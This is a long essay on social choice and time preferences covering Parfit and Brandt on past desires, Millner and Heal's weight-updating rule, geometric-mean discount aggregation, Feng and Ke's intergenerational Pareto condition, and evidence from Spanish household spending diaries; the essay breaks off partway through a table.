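A person lives for finitely many days, so she can give all her daily selves equal weight. The problem matters more for families or states that plan without an end date. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) considers artificial agents that serve several generations of people, and proposes historical discounting, a strategy that gives up some time consistency for fairness between the generations.

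### The standing of past wishes

When the philosopher Derek Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. After he lost it, he asked whether the old desire still gave him a reason to write poems. Richard Hare asked the same about his boyhood ambition to drive trains. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision even partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew takes Brandt to mean that past selves should always get a weight of zero, the rule that breaks the plan in the three-date example.

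Brandt discussed a possible counterexample, which he attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt suggested that one could ignore Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew objects that Bill would then have nothing on which to base his choice, since Brandt has already excluded his old values. Brandt could answer that the relevant desire is the one Bill would have if he were calm, which may well be the old one.

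Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his atheist values and that fear is keeping him from acting on them. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and then has a fatal accident on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her values really have changed. On this reading, Bill's case doesn't support counting past values, since his present values are enough to determine what he should do.

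Pettigrew finds a stronger case for giving weight to a past self's preferences when that self made sacrifices. The argument starts with Roshni, whose late grandmother put her own interests aside to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. Most people would allow Roshni to let that wish change her decision. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band, and practiced and studied instead of seeing her friends. Two weeks ago Blandine lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place partly to those years of work, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her earlier ambition.

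An obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its wish for as long as it existed. This will persuade someone who already thinks of a person as a series of selves, but not someone who thinks that Blandine is one person who changed her mind.

Pettigrew also concedes that the comparison fails if a person's values are estimates of what is objectively worthwhile. Blandine's present estimate would then already take her earlier ones into account, while Roshni's might not reflect what her grandmother knew. He rejects this view of values, but it fits some changes in patience. A fifty-year-old who regrets how little she saved at twenty may think she was wrong about how much her later life would matter.

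Pettigrew goes further and defends what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, under which a present self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves is obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight. Libertarians reject the corresponding principle for different people. Robert Nozick argued that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it, even if you are glad to have it. Pettigrew answers in part that almost every political system enforces some positive obligations.

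Even if the Beneficiary Principle is right, it does not guarantee time consistency. In the three-date example, self 0 gave up nothing, so it has no claim under the principle when the person reconsiders at date 1. If self 0 had given something up to make the later rewards possible, it would have a claim to some weight, but the plan would stand only if that weight were more than two thirds of self 0's original weight. Whether a given sacrifice is large enough depends on the exchange rate between sacrifices and obligations, which differs between versions of the principle.

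### Equal weights and shifting weights

A person could give all her selves the same weight throughout her life instead of judging them one by one. Pettigrew considers this the only principled way to keep the weights constant, but he denies that rationality requires it. He shares few memories, beliefs or values with the self he will be in fifty years, and he would feel alienated from decisions in which that self counted as much as his present one. Critics of utilitarianism have made a similar complaint about giving everyone's interests equal weight. A utilitarian can reply that morality is meant to take people beyond their own point of view, but Pettigrew sees no reason for a theory of individual choice to do so.

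Pettigrew would instead let people give more weight to selves with whom they are more closely connected. In LSE's *dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that passes from one member to the next. The head may give some extra weight to her own projects but is still answerable to her colleagues. The weights of 1, 0.3, 0.24 and so on fit this description, and in that case plans don't change when the next self takes over. He accepts that in many other cases they will.

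A person whose preferences shift in this way can end up worse off after a series of trades. Suppose the person in the three-date example adds up the utilities of only her present and later selves, and already has a claim to the 8 utiles at date 2. At date 0, she gives up half a utile to exchange them for the 10 at date 1, since 15 − 0.5 is more than 14. At date 1, she gives up another utile to get the 8 back, since 12 − 1 is more than 10. She then has the same claim she started with, but has given up utiles at both dates. Selves 0 and 1 are each worse off by 1 utile, and self 2 is no better off.

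The philosopher Arif Ahmed and many economists take this vulnerability as a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew disagrees, arguing that no alternative preferences do better in every situation. He imagines preferring a ticket for the musical *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon, and paying a little each time to get the one he prefers. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved both payments. But if a friend had offered him a single choice in the morning, that constant preference would have led him to choose *In the Heights*, when his actual morning self wanted *Hamilton*.

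Pettigrew contrasts changing preferences with beliefs that violate the laws of probability. Both expose a person to sure losses, but with such beliefs, some other set of beliefs would do better on average over the bets she might face, whatever turns out to be true. That comparison needs a fixed measure of how good the outcomes are, which changing preferences do not provide.

His argument works for the theater tickets, where the morning and afternoon selves disagree about the outcome. It is less convincing for the two trades, because no self prefers their result to keeping the original 8 utiles. Even so, the problem may be her lack of foresight rather than her shifting preferences. If she had predicted the second trade, as Hammond's sophisticated chooser would, she would have refused the first.

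### Unanimity among the selves of one date

A change that benefits everyone's present self may harm an earlier self. Luttmer and Mariotti (2005), in *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, study a three-period economy in which people consume separately and their preferences may change between the first period and the second. A division of goods is date-1 Pareto efficient if no other feasible division is better for someone's date-1 self and at least as good for everyone else's. Date-2 efficiency applies the same test to the date-2 selves. A division is renegotiation-proof if it is date-2 efficient and no other date-2 efficient division is a Pareto improvement for the date-1 selves.

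If everyone has the same discount factors, the date-1 efficient divisions and the renegotiation-proof ones are the same, even when everyone is present-biased. An efficient division then shares out each period's goods to maximize a weighted sum of that period's utilities. The common discount factors do not affect this sharing, so the division is still efficient at date 2. If people have different discount factors, the two sets are the same only if everyone is time inconsistent to the same degree. Exponential discounters with different factors meet this condition because none of them is time inconsistent.

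Suppose a woman is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, and a man discounts exponentially at 0.9. At date 1, both value a utile at date 3 at 0.9 of a utile at date 2. At date 2, he still does, but she values it at only 0.63. Suppose also that an extra unit of consumption gives either of them 1 utile in either period, and that he offers her one unit at date 2 in return for 1.3 units at date 3. She gains 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 and he gains 1.17 − 1 = 0.17, so both agree. Her date-1 self, however, valued this exchange at 0.63 − 0.74 = −0.11. Under renegotiation-proofness, that self cannot block the deal, which is consistent with Brandt's position on past wishes.

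Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, look for a standard that a plan can meet at every date. They study governments that benefit from making promises they will later want to break. Economists usually recommend that such a government commit to the plan that is best as judged at the first date. Brendon and Ellison quote the economist Lars Svensson's question, "What is special about date zero?", and prove that in the long run this plan is generally worse than some feasible alternative, as judged at every current and future date.

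One of their own tests excludes a policy if the government would strictly prefer another at every date from now on. Applied to a person, the test would exclude a plan if she would strictly prefer another now and at every later date, without requiring her to honor a wish she no longer has. But it often leaves her with more than one plan. In the three-date example, it excludes neither the 10 utiles nor the 8, because the 10 gives her the higher total at date 0 and the 8 gives her the higher total at date 1.

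## Keeping to plans by letting the weights change

On Monday, the pair with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 plans to pass up 10 utiles on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday. If it gives both parties equal weight again on Tuesday, it breaks the plan. Millner and Heal show that the pair keeps the plan if it multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor overnight, so weights of 1 and 1 on Monday become 0.5 and 0.8 on Tuesday.

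| Option on Tuesday | Value to impatient party | Value to patient party | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 utiles on Tuesday | 10 | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| 15 utiles on Wednesday | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 | 13.35 |

The new weights reproduce the totals of 13 and 13.35 that led the pair to plan to wait.

### Deriving the rule

Let wᵢ(t) be the weight of party i at date t. The aggregate at that date is

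Vₜ(C) = w₁(t)·U₁(C) + w₂(t)·U₂(C) + …

For an exponential discounter, Uᵢ(a, C) = uᵢ(a) + δᵢ·Uᵢ(C), so

Vₜ(a, C) = [w₁(t)·u₁(a) + w₂(t)·u₂(a) + …] + w₁(t)δ₁·U₁(C) + w₂(t)δ₂·U₂(C) + …

The part in brackets is the same whether C or some other stream D follows a. When the aggregate at date t compares what happens from date t + 1 on, it therefore gives party i a weight of wᵢ(t)δᵢ. Time consistency requires the aggregate at date t + 1 to rank those futures in the same way, and it does so if wᵢ(t + 1) is proportional to wᵢ(t)δᵢ. Repeating this step from date 0 and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives

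wᵢ(t) = wᵢδᵢᵗ / (w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + …),

where wᵢ is the starting weight. This is the same expression as party i's share of the multiplier in Monday's sum. On day t, the pair weights its parties exactly as it did on Monday when it looked ahead to day t.

Millner and Heal state that a weighted sum is time consistent only if its weights follow this rule. Wei Ma's 2023 correction to their paper shows that this is true if all the discount factors differ, as the pair's do, but that other weights can also work when some are equal. For example, if three parties have the same utility function and discount factors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, moving weight between the first two has no effect on any choice.

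The weights could depend on everything the parties have consumed, but under the rule they depend only on the starting weights and the time elapsed. Time invariance requires constant weights, so a sum that gives weight to parties with different discount factors can be time consistent or time invariant, but not both. The same rule appears in machine learning research on agents with several objectives.

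The pair's preferences are still not stationary, so an experimenter who tested the pair only on Monday would find present bias. But its discount factor for the next day rises during the week as Monday's sum implied, whereas the discount factor of a pair that re-aggregates returns to 0.65 every morning.

### The most patient party takes over

This consistency requires the impatient party to lose influence over time. Its weight relative to the patient party's falls by three eighths every day, and after ten days it has about 0.9 percent of the total weight. With more than two parties, the weight of everyone except the most patient approaches zero.

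In Monday's sum, the patient party dominates only comparisons between distant dates. Under the updating rule, it also comes to dominate choices about the present. On Monday, the pair gives up 10 immediate utiles only for more than about 15.4 a day later. By day ten, the pair accepts anything above 12.54, close to the patient party's own threshold of 12.5.

The aggregate still isn't a dictatorship, because both parties had equal weight when the pair ranked its possible futures on Monday. The impatient party used most of its influence on the first few days, which it cared about most.

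The same weights emerge when people divide resources efficiently. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, studies a group that pools its capital, produces a single good and decides how much to save and how much each member consumes. He lets the weights vary and derives the rule for updating them from the conditions for a Pareto optimal plan. If the pair could divide its consumption and each party's utility were the logarithm of what it consumed, an efficient plan would give each party a share of the day's consumption equal to its weight.

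In Alcalá's model, the group's discount factor at each date is the average of the members' factors, weighted by their current weights. *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects* (Ma, 2025) shows that when each person's discount factor is random, a standard Pareto condition implies that the planner's factor is also an average of the individual ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. When discount factors are known and fixed, as the pair's are, a group that averages them this way keeps to its plans only if the weights shift toward its more patient members.

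Economists noticed the dominance of the most patient long before they connected it with time consistency. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people discounted at different rates, society would eventually divide into a thrifty class with all it could want and an improvident class living at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the long-run steady state, the most patient households own all the capital. The interest rate is just high enough for them to maintain their wealth, but too low to make saving worthwhile for anyone else.

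Becker's impatient households keep their wages, but the updating rule guarantees the impatient party no minimum share. Adding a minimum brings the inconsistency back. Suppose the pair never lets the impatient party's share fall below 20 percent. Once the share reaches that limit, the weights stay at 20 and 80 percent. The pair then plans to pass up 10 utiles tomorrow for 13.3 the day after, since the totals are 7.40 and 7.47. When tomorrow comes, the totals are 10 and 9.84, so the pair takes the 10 utiles.

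### Counting from a starting date

It seems arbitrary that a motive should lose influence just because a day has passed. If the only reason for using weights of 0.5 and 0.8 on Tuesday is that they reproduce Monday's plan, the pair is just being resolute in McClennen's sense, and we have redescribed its resolution as a preference.

Millner and Heal give an equivalent description in which the weights never change. Even on later days, each party counts all utility from Monday onward and discounts it back to Monday. On Tuesday, 10 utiles that day are still worth 5 to the impatient party and 8 to the patient one, because Tuesday is one day after the start. Monday's consumption adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. With both weights equal to 1, the totals are again 13 and 13.35.

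An exponential discounter ranks possible futures the same way whether she looks forward from today or counts from a fixed date, so her choices cannot show which she does. Conversely, a pair that re-aggregates with equal weights every day could be described as counting from Monday and raising the weights to 2 and 1.25 on Tuesday. Whether constant weights treat the parties equally therefore depends on how we measure each party's utility, so they are not a neutral default. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice between time consistency and time invariance must be normative.

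One reason they suggest for counting from the start is that people may go on enjoying the memory of past consumption. The formula fits this badly. On day ten, the impatient party would have to value one utile from the first Monday as much as 1,024 utiles today, and the patient party as much as about nine. Memories usually fade, and it would be odd if they mattered most to the least patient party. Their other suggestion is that some dates are ethically important whatever people remember. This is more promising, but it requires a reason for choosing a particular date.

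Over a whole life, the choice of starting age matters a great deal. Suppose a woman has one motive with an annual discount factor of 0.9 and another with 0.97. If they have equal weight when she is twenty, the impatient motive has 18 percent of the weight at forty and 5 percent at sixty. If they have equal weight at forty instead, the impatient motive still has 18 percent at sixty. Suppose that at sixty she can take 100 utiles that year or 104 the year after. With equal weights at twenty, the later 104 are worth 100.5 to her now, so she waits, but with equal weights at forty they are worth only 99.6, so she takes the 100.

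She would keep to her plans with either starting date, so time consistency gives her no reason to prefer one. She also cannot choose the date separately from the weights, because equal weights at twenty lead to exactly the same choices from forty on as weights of 18 and 82 percent at forty. She needs to know when, if ever, her motives deserve equal weight. Svensson's question of what is special about date zero applies to her as much as to a government.

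Birth is the least arbitrary date, but a newborn has hardly any of the motives that an adult has to reconcile. If the two motives had equal weight at birth, the impatient one would have only 18 percent of the weight by the time she was twenty, before she had made many important decisions. The start of adulthood avoids this problem, but there is still no obvious reason why the balance of motives at eighteen should govern decisions at seventy.

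She could instead start counting afresh when she begins each project, such as a degree or a savings plan. This seems natural as long as her projects don't compete. Suppose the pair in the running example started one project on Monday and another on Wednesday. On Wednesday, it can have either 10 utiles immediately from the second project or 15 on Thursday from the first, but not both. If it counts from Monday, the 15 utiles are worth about 10.7 immediate ones, so it waits. If it counts from Wednesday, they are worth 9.75, so it takes the 10. Neither starting date is better justified than the other, because the choice involves both projects.

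### The twins and the oil field

Millner and Heal argue for time consistency using a case with a clear starting date. Ada and Bertha are identical twins with equal wealth and no partners or children. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. On their sixtieth birthday, they learn that they will inherit the fortune of a distant cousin who died without a will. A planner who thinks they deserve equal shares splits the money equally and lets them spend it as they like.

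If the planner's preferences are time consistent, she never has to revisit the decision. If they are time invariant, she should look at the twins ten years later as if the inheritance had just arrived. By then Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has of hers. The planner disregards past spending, so she takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. If Ada had 20 left and Bertha 70, each would end up with 45.

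Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha, because Ada should take responsibility for what she spent. The date of the inheritance is a natural point to count from, since the sisters acquired equal claims then. The time-invariant planner also weakens Bertha's reason to save. If Bertha expects the planner to come back, she knows she will lose half of every extra unit she saves.

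In an earlier version of the paper, Millner and Heal compare the two kinds of planner in a model that covers common resources and public goods. Planners with time-consistent preferences achieve the best possible outcome, but those with time-invariant preferences do not. A group whose planner has time-invariant preferences can do strictly better without a planner, by dividing a common resource into private property or by voting on a public good.

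Their case for time invariance is about a nation that discovers a huge oil deposit, which will last for generations. The nation will invest the revenue in public goods that benefit all citizens equally. Some citizens discount the welfare of later generations heavily and others do not. Each generation decides how much to extract.

A planner could avoid inconsistency by adding up the lifetime utilities of all citizens, past, present and future, with fixed weights. But the living would then have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal think each generation is more likely to negotiate a compromise among its own members' opinions. If the mix of opinions stays the same, the compromise will be time invariant, and each generation will be less patient than the previous one planned.

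They offer this as a description of how the nation would behave, without claiming that it ought to. The earlier generation has no vote when the later one decides, so its plan survives only if the later one chooses to respect it. In the twins' case, everyone with a claim is present throughout and can object if the planner ignores what has already happened.

### Which case a single life resembles

Over a short period, a person's motives are like the twins. Someone who plans a week and then lives through it wants both comfort and health on Monday and still wants both on Friday. No new motive appears midweek that was absent when the plan was made.

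The argument about fairness doesn't carry over so easily to motives. Ada has less money at seventy because she spent more in her sixties, whereas motives share all their consumption. Suppose the only decision in the running example is whether to take 10 utiles on Tuesday or wait for 15 on Wednesday. The impatient party gets nothing on Monday and is overruled about Tuesday. Its share of the weight still falls to 28 percent by Wednesday, as it would if it had got its way on both days.

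The impatient party had an equal say when the pair made the plan on Monday, and it lost because the patient party stood to gain more. The plan was therefore fair as judged on Monday, but that doesn't show that the impatient party should count for less in a new decision on Wednesday that the plan did not anticipate. Making a party's weight depend on how much it had actually received would answer this complaint, but the pair would then no longer be following the updating rule and could break their plans again.

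Over decades, a life is more like the oil field. A woman who has a child at thirty-five may begin to care about the distant future in a way she did not at twenty, and the rule does not determine how much weight a new motive should get. Other motives fade. She may also reconsider how much weight her motives deserve without thinking of her twenty-year-old self, who can no longer object. Re-aggregation is therefore a plausible description of how people live, but, as in the oil case, that does not justify it.

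The twins example is therefore a better argument for keeping the week's plans than for governing a whole life by the weights of one early date. The drawback of updating the weights is also smaller in a short plan. With annual discount factors of 0.9 and 0.97, the impatient motive's share falls only from 50 percent to 48 percent in a year.

### Spanish couples

Households provide some evidence about whether groups with different discount factors keep to a single plan. In *Consume now or later*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) used spending diaries that Spanish families kept for a survey between 1985 and 1997. They selected 2,083 married couples whose employment and number of children were stable, and looked at eight categories of goods, including food, clothing, transport and heating, over four consecutive quarters.

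They tested each couple separately without assuming a particular utility function. In the first test, they checked whether the couple's spending could be the best plan it could afford at the recorded prices, given some increasing utility function with diminishing returns and a single quarterly discount factor between 0.9 and 1. In the second, they let each spouse have a different utility function and discount factor, and assumed the couple maximized a weighted sum of the spouses' discounted utilities with fixed weights.

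A flexible model will fit almost any behavior, so Adams and colleagues also generated random spending patterns and recorded how many passed each test. They measured predictive success as the share of couples that pass minus the share of random patterns that pass, so a model that does no better than chance scores zero.

| Model | Couples that pass | Random patterns that fail | Predictive success |
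|---|---|---|---|
| One discount factor for the couple | 14.0% | 84.9% | −0.01 |
| A separate factor for each spouse, fixed weights | 97.2% | 59.4% | 0.57 |
| Equal factors, up to three changes of weights | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

The first model does no better than chance, and allowing for errors in the recorded prices or quantities hardly helps. It does somewhat better for 189 people living alone, with a score of 0.14. Nearly every couple passes the third model's test, but only because nearly anyone would. Adams and colleagues conclude that differences in the spouses' patience are the main source of time inconsistency in couples, and that there is no need to assume that individuals are inconsistent. The differences can be small. About three quarters of the couples that passed the second test needed a gap of no more than 0.02 between the spouses' quarterly discount factors to pass.

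Millner and Heal draw the opposite conclusion about consistency from the same numbers. Adams and colleagues call a couple time consistent only if it has a single discount factor and constant weights, which amounts to requiring both stationarity and time invariance. The second model fixes the weights and counts each spouse's utility from the first quarter. This describes the updating rule over a lifetime, so a couple that fits the model is carrying out a single plan. On this reading, 97.2 percent of the couples behaved like time-consistent groups.

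Millner and Heal are right about what the model means, but the data only weakly support the claim that couples update their weights. Adams and colleagues did not test a couple that has different discount factors and returns to its original weights every quarter. No family stayed in the survey for more than eight quarters, and over that period such a couple would be hard to distinguish from one that updates. If the spouses' factors are 0.98 and 1 and their weights start equal, updating reduces the less patient spouse's share only to 48.5 percent by the fourth quarter, though it would fall to 31 percent after ten years. The survey also did not record which spouse consumed what, so a couple passes if any division of the goods between the spouses fits the model.

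A couple may also have reasons to abandon the rule. Adams and colleagues explain that once an efficient plan has made the impatient spouse's share small enough, that spouse may do better by leaving, and can demand a larger share in return for staying. Maurizio Mazzocco modeled this in 2007 by letting a spouse's weight rise just enough to prevent a divorce. When he tested the model with fixed weights on his data, he rejected it. Adams and colleagues suspect that his result came from restrictive assumptions or his use of a synthetic panel, and they consider fixed weights plausible over a single year.

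In a later test, *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2018) extend the model with two discount factors to allow more systematically for mistakes in the spending diaries. They let the discount factors vary randomly across households. They also keep the spouses' weights fixed from the first observation, so their model again describes a couple that carries out one plan.

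## Keeping a single discount factor by weakening unanimity

A pair that updates its weights keeps to its plans and never overrules both parties, but its impatient party gradually loses influence. The pair could instead settle on one discount factor, such as 0.65, and apply it every day. It would then discount exponentially, so its preferences would be stationary, time invariant and time consistent, and neither party would lose influence over time. But the pair would sometimes have to reject a change that both parties want, such as the three-period swap in Jackson and Yariv's proof.

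### Rewards on a single date

This conflict never arises if the pair chooses only between dated rewards, meaning single payments at a single time. Any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.8 respects unanimity on such choices, so unanimity doesn't determine which one to use.

In *Decreasing Impatience*, Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) look for a rule that can combine any discounters, including non-exponential ones. They model each party as a list of multipliers, one for each date, that starts at 1 and never rises. The rule combines these lists into one.

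The rule must respect unanimity on dated rewards. If every party likes one dated reward at least as much as another, the aggregate must too, and its preference must be strict if any party's is. The rule must also satisfy a condition adapted from Arrow, independence of irrelevant alternatives. How the aggregate compares rewards at two dates may depend only on how the parties compare rewards at those dates. For example, the rule may not choose between a reward on Tuesday and one on Wednesday based on how patient each party is about next year.

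Their time consistency condition requires two ways of ranking rewards to agree once some days have passed. In the first, the group keeps using its original aggregate. In the second, every party treats the new date as the start, and the group combines their preferences again by the same rule. Chambers and colleagues point out that this differs from Halevy's property because it is a condition on the rule rather than on a ranking. It is also more demanding, since the group has to re-aggregate and still reach the same plan. Updating the weights doesn't satisfy the condition, because the rule then changes from day to day.

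Only weighted geometric means satisfy all three conditions. Such a mean raises each party's multiplier to a positive power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. Under independence, the aggregate's multiplier for a wait depends only on the parties' multipliers for that wait. Under time consistency, its multiplier for a two-stage wait is the product of its multipliers for the stages. An increasing function that preserves products in this way must be a product of powers of the parties' multipliers. The powers must add up to 1 because a wait that halves a reward's value for every party must also halve it for the aggregate.

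For the pair, equal powers give a discount factor of √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.632. The theorem also allows unequal powers, which can give any other factor strictly between 0.5 and 0.8. For example, a power of 0.44 for the impatient party gives 0.65.

A simple average of the parties' discount factors can contradict a preference they share. Suppose one party applies a discount factor of 0.5 to the first day and 0.8 to the second, and another does the reverse. Both value a utile two days away at 0.4 utiles today, so both prefer 10 utiles today to 24 in two days. Averaging their factors for each day gives 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, which makes the 24 utiles worth 10.14 today, so the aggregate prefers to wait. Taking the geometric mean instead gives 0.4, which preserves the shared preference.

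This argument depends on including parties who are not exponential discounters. If the rule only has to combine exponential discounters, the simple average also meets all three conditions. The geometric mean still has the advantage of not depending on the length of a period. Over two-day periods, the pair's factors are 0.25 and 0.64, and their simple average corresponds to 0.667 a day, compared with 0.65 when the periods are one day long. The geometric mean corresponds to 0.632 a day for both period lengths.

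The geometric mean does not solve the problem with streams. Under it, the three-period swap is worth 41.25 − 82.22 + 40, or about −0.97, so the swap is rejected even though each party would gain 1.25. Chambers and colleagues regard trade-offs within streams as irrelevant to their exercise, and note that requiring unanimity on them would lead back to a weighted sum.

A compromise discount factor will not overrule a preference the pair shares about a project whose losses all come before its gains, because such a project only moves consumption later. It can overrule a shared preference when a project has gains both before and after a loss, or losses both before and after a gain. An example is a mine that is expensive to open, profitable for years and then expensive to clean up.

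### Rewards at uncertain dates

The conflict returns even with a single reward if its date is uncertain. Suppose the pair can have either 93 utiles tomorrow for certain, or 100 utiles that arrive today with a 30 percent chance and in two days otherwise. Under expected discounted utility, the uncertain reward is worth the average of its discounted values over the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities.

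| Who values the options | 100 utiles today or in two days | 93 utiles tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient party, factor 0.5 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| Patient party, factor 0.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Aggregate, factor 0.65 | 59.58 | 60.45 |

Both parties prefer the uncertain date, but the aggregate has the opposite preference. The probabilities have the same role here as the amounts did in the three-period swap. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the parties share a utility function, an aggregate that respects unanimity over such options and maximizes expected discounted utility must have the same preferences as one of the parties.

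Dictatorship can be avoided if the aggregate is allowed to belong to a wider class, which Mu and colleagues call monotone stationary time preferences. A ranking in this class places larger rewards and earlier dates higher, and does not jump when a reward or a known date changes slightly. It also stays the same when both options are delayed further by the same amount, even a random one, as long as the delay is independent of the original dates. Someone with such a ranking can replace any uncertain date with a known one that she likes equally well, then discount exponentially to that date. Expected discounted utility is one way of finding the known date, but the class allows others.

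In the example, the uncertain date is as good as a certain delay of 1.07 days to the impatient party and 1.30 days to the patient one. Mu and colleagues show that a ranking in the wider class respects unanimity exactly when its equivalent certain delay is a weighted average of the parties' equivalent delays and it has the corresponding discount rate.

Multiplying the parties' expected discounted utilities, each raised to a fixed power, gives the same rankings. With equal powers, the uncertain date scores 47.5 × 74.8 = 3,553 and tomorrow scores 46.5 × 74.4 ≈ 3,460, so the pair prefers the uncertain date, as each party does. For rewards at certain dates, this product ranks options as the geometric mean does. It is stationary because delaying both options multiplies a party's values for them by the same number. The product is not stationary for consumption streams, because putting the same consumption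 before both options adds to each party's utility instead of multiplying it.

The wider class also has a drawback, because an aggregate that mixes several discount rates violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Under that axiom, a preference between two options should not change when each is replaced by a coin toss between it and the same third option.

Suppose the pair gets 100 utiles today if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the pair chooses between 100 utiles tomorrow and a gamble that gives 100 today with a 63.5 percent chance and 100 in fifty days otherwise. Before the toss, planning to take the 100 tomorrow is worth 75 to the impatient party and 90 to the patient one, while planning to take the gamble is worth 81.75 to each. The products of the two parties' values are 6,750 and 6,683, so the pair plans to take the 100 tomorrow. After tails, the products are 50 × 80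 = 4,000 for the 100 tomorrow and about 4,032 for the gamble, so the pair breaks its plan and takes the gamble, although no time has passed.

Expected discounted utility is not obviously the right standard, since it implies that people always prefer an uncertain date to a certain one with the same average delay. In a 2020 experiment by DeJarnette and three co-authors, which Mu and colleagues cite, only 2.9 percent of subjects preferred the uncertain date in all five choices. This evidence does not favor the aggregates that respect unanimity, because they have the same implication.

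### Keeping unanimity over streams

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, do not restrict the options in this way. They arrive at a weighted sum of utilities, a maxmin rule or a multi-utilitarian rule, depending on which conditions one accepts. All three respect unanimity over streams but give up the single discount factor.

The maxmin rule scores a stream by its lowest value to any party, after multiplying each party's utility by 1 − δ so that the rule doesn't simply follow the impatient party. Ten utiles today are worth 5 to the impatient party and 2 to the patient one, and 15 tomorrow are worth 3.75 and 2.4. The lowest values are 2 and 2.4, so the pair waits. If both rewards are delayed by two days, the lowest values are 1.25 for the 10 and 0.94 for the 15, both from the impatient party, so the pair switches to the 10, which is the opposite of present bias.

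In an earlier draft, Chambers and Echenique defend a weaker form of stationarity that the maxmin rule does satisfy. If people like smooth streams, putting the same amount in front of two streams can reverse their ranking by making one of them smoother. Chambers and Echenique therefore require only that if a stream is at least as good as a constant stream of θ, it remains so when θ is put first and the rest is delayed by one period.

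The multi-utilitarian rule scores a stream by the lowest of several weighted sums. For example, the pair might consider every division of the weight between 40:60 and 60:40. With only one division the rule is a weighted sum, and with all possible divisions it is the maxmin rule. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, extend the maxmin rule in a different way. They add a penalty to the value under each discount factor before taking the lowest, so that less credible factors rarely determine the score. They acknowledge that someone who follows their rule is time inconsistent.

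The earlier draft also discusses a rule that ranks two streams only when their order is the same under every discount factor in some set. This rule respects unanimity and is stationary, but under it the pair cannot rank 10 utiles today against 15 tomorrow.

### Changing whose agreement counts

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) keeps a single discount factor and weakens unanimity by requiring more people to agree. The planner decides for many generations, whose members each live for one period and care about consumption from then on. If she has to follow every unanimous preference of the people alive now, she must generally adopt the preferences of one of them. In Feng and Ke's weaker condition, she has to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone in later generations shares it too. They also suggest reading the later generations as a person's future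 selves.

For the pair, this means asking Tuesday's and Wednesday's parties about the three-period swap as well as Monday's. By Tuesday the 41.25 utiles are in the past, and the parties would only be giving up 130 for 100 a day later. That is worth −80 to the impatient party and −50 to the patient one. Tuesday's parties therefore oppose the swap that Monday's favor, so the parties are not unanimous and an aggregate with a factor of 0.65 may reject it.

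Giving weight to later selves makes an aggregate more patient. Feng and Ke find that if exponential discounters share a utility function and the horizon is finite, the aggregate only has to be more patient than the least patient party. For the pair, an aggregate with any discount factor above 0.5 can satisfy the new unanimity condition while giving each party some weight at every date.

That weight may be tiny. Suppose the pair uses a discount factor of 0.65 and looks thirty days ahead. The other parties can only add to the total, so the patient party's share of today's weight, multiplied by 0.8³⁰, can't exceed 0.65³⁰. Its share is therefore at most 0.2 percent, and the aggregate mostly follows the impatient party and its later selves.

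The result changes if no party's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', as we would expect of motives with different aims. Over a long enough horizon, a factor below the most patient party's then violates even the weaker unanimity condition. The aggregate's utility function has to mix the parties' tastes in the same proportions every day, so each party's own selves must combine to give the aggregate's discount factor. Counting later selves can only raise a party's factor, so the pair would need a factor above 0.8. At 0.9, it would give up 10 utiles today for 12 tomorrow, which neither of today's parties wants.

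In a supplement, Feng and Ke show that the planner can also ignore some individuals, provided that those she counts have the same range of tastes in every generation. A discount factor above the highest of theirs still works. But if tastes change between generations, the planner may be unable to use the same utility function in every period. Only the first generation cares about consumption in the first period, so she must use that generation's tastes for that period, but she must mix both generations' tastes for the second. A person who expects her own tastes to change has the same difficulty.

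The case for consulting later generations is strongest when they are different people from those alive today. The swap then gives 41.25 utiles to people alive today, and the loss falls on people alive tomorrow. Within one life, the person who bears the loss on Tuesday also enjoyed the 41.25 utiles on Monday, so her objection carries less weight.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

One could also doubt that today's parties really agree. The swap combines a loan of 41.25 utiles today for 65 tomorrow with an investment of another 65 tomorrow for 100 the day after.

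| Who values the parts | Loan | Investment | Whole swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient party, factor 0.5 | 8.75 | −7.5 | 1.25 |
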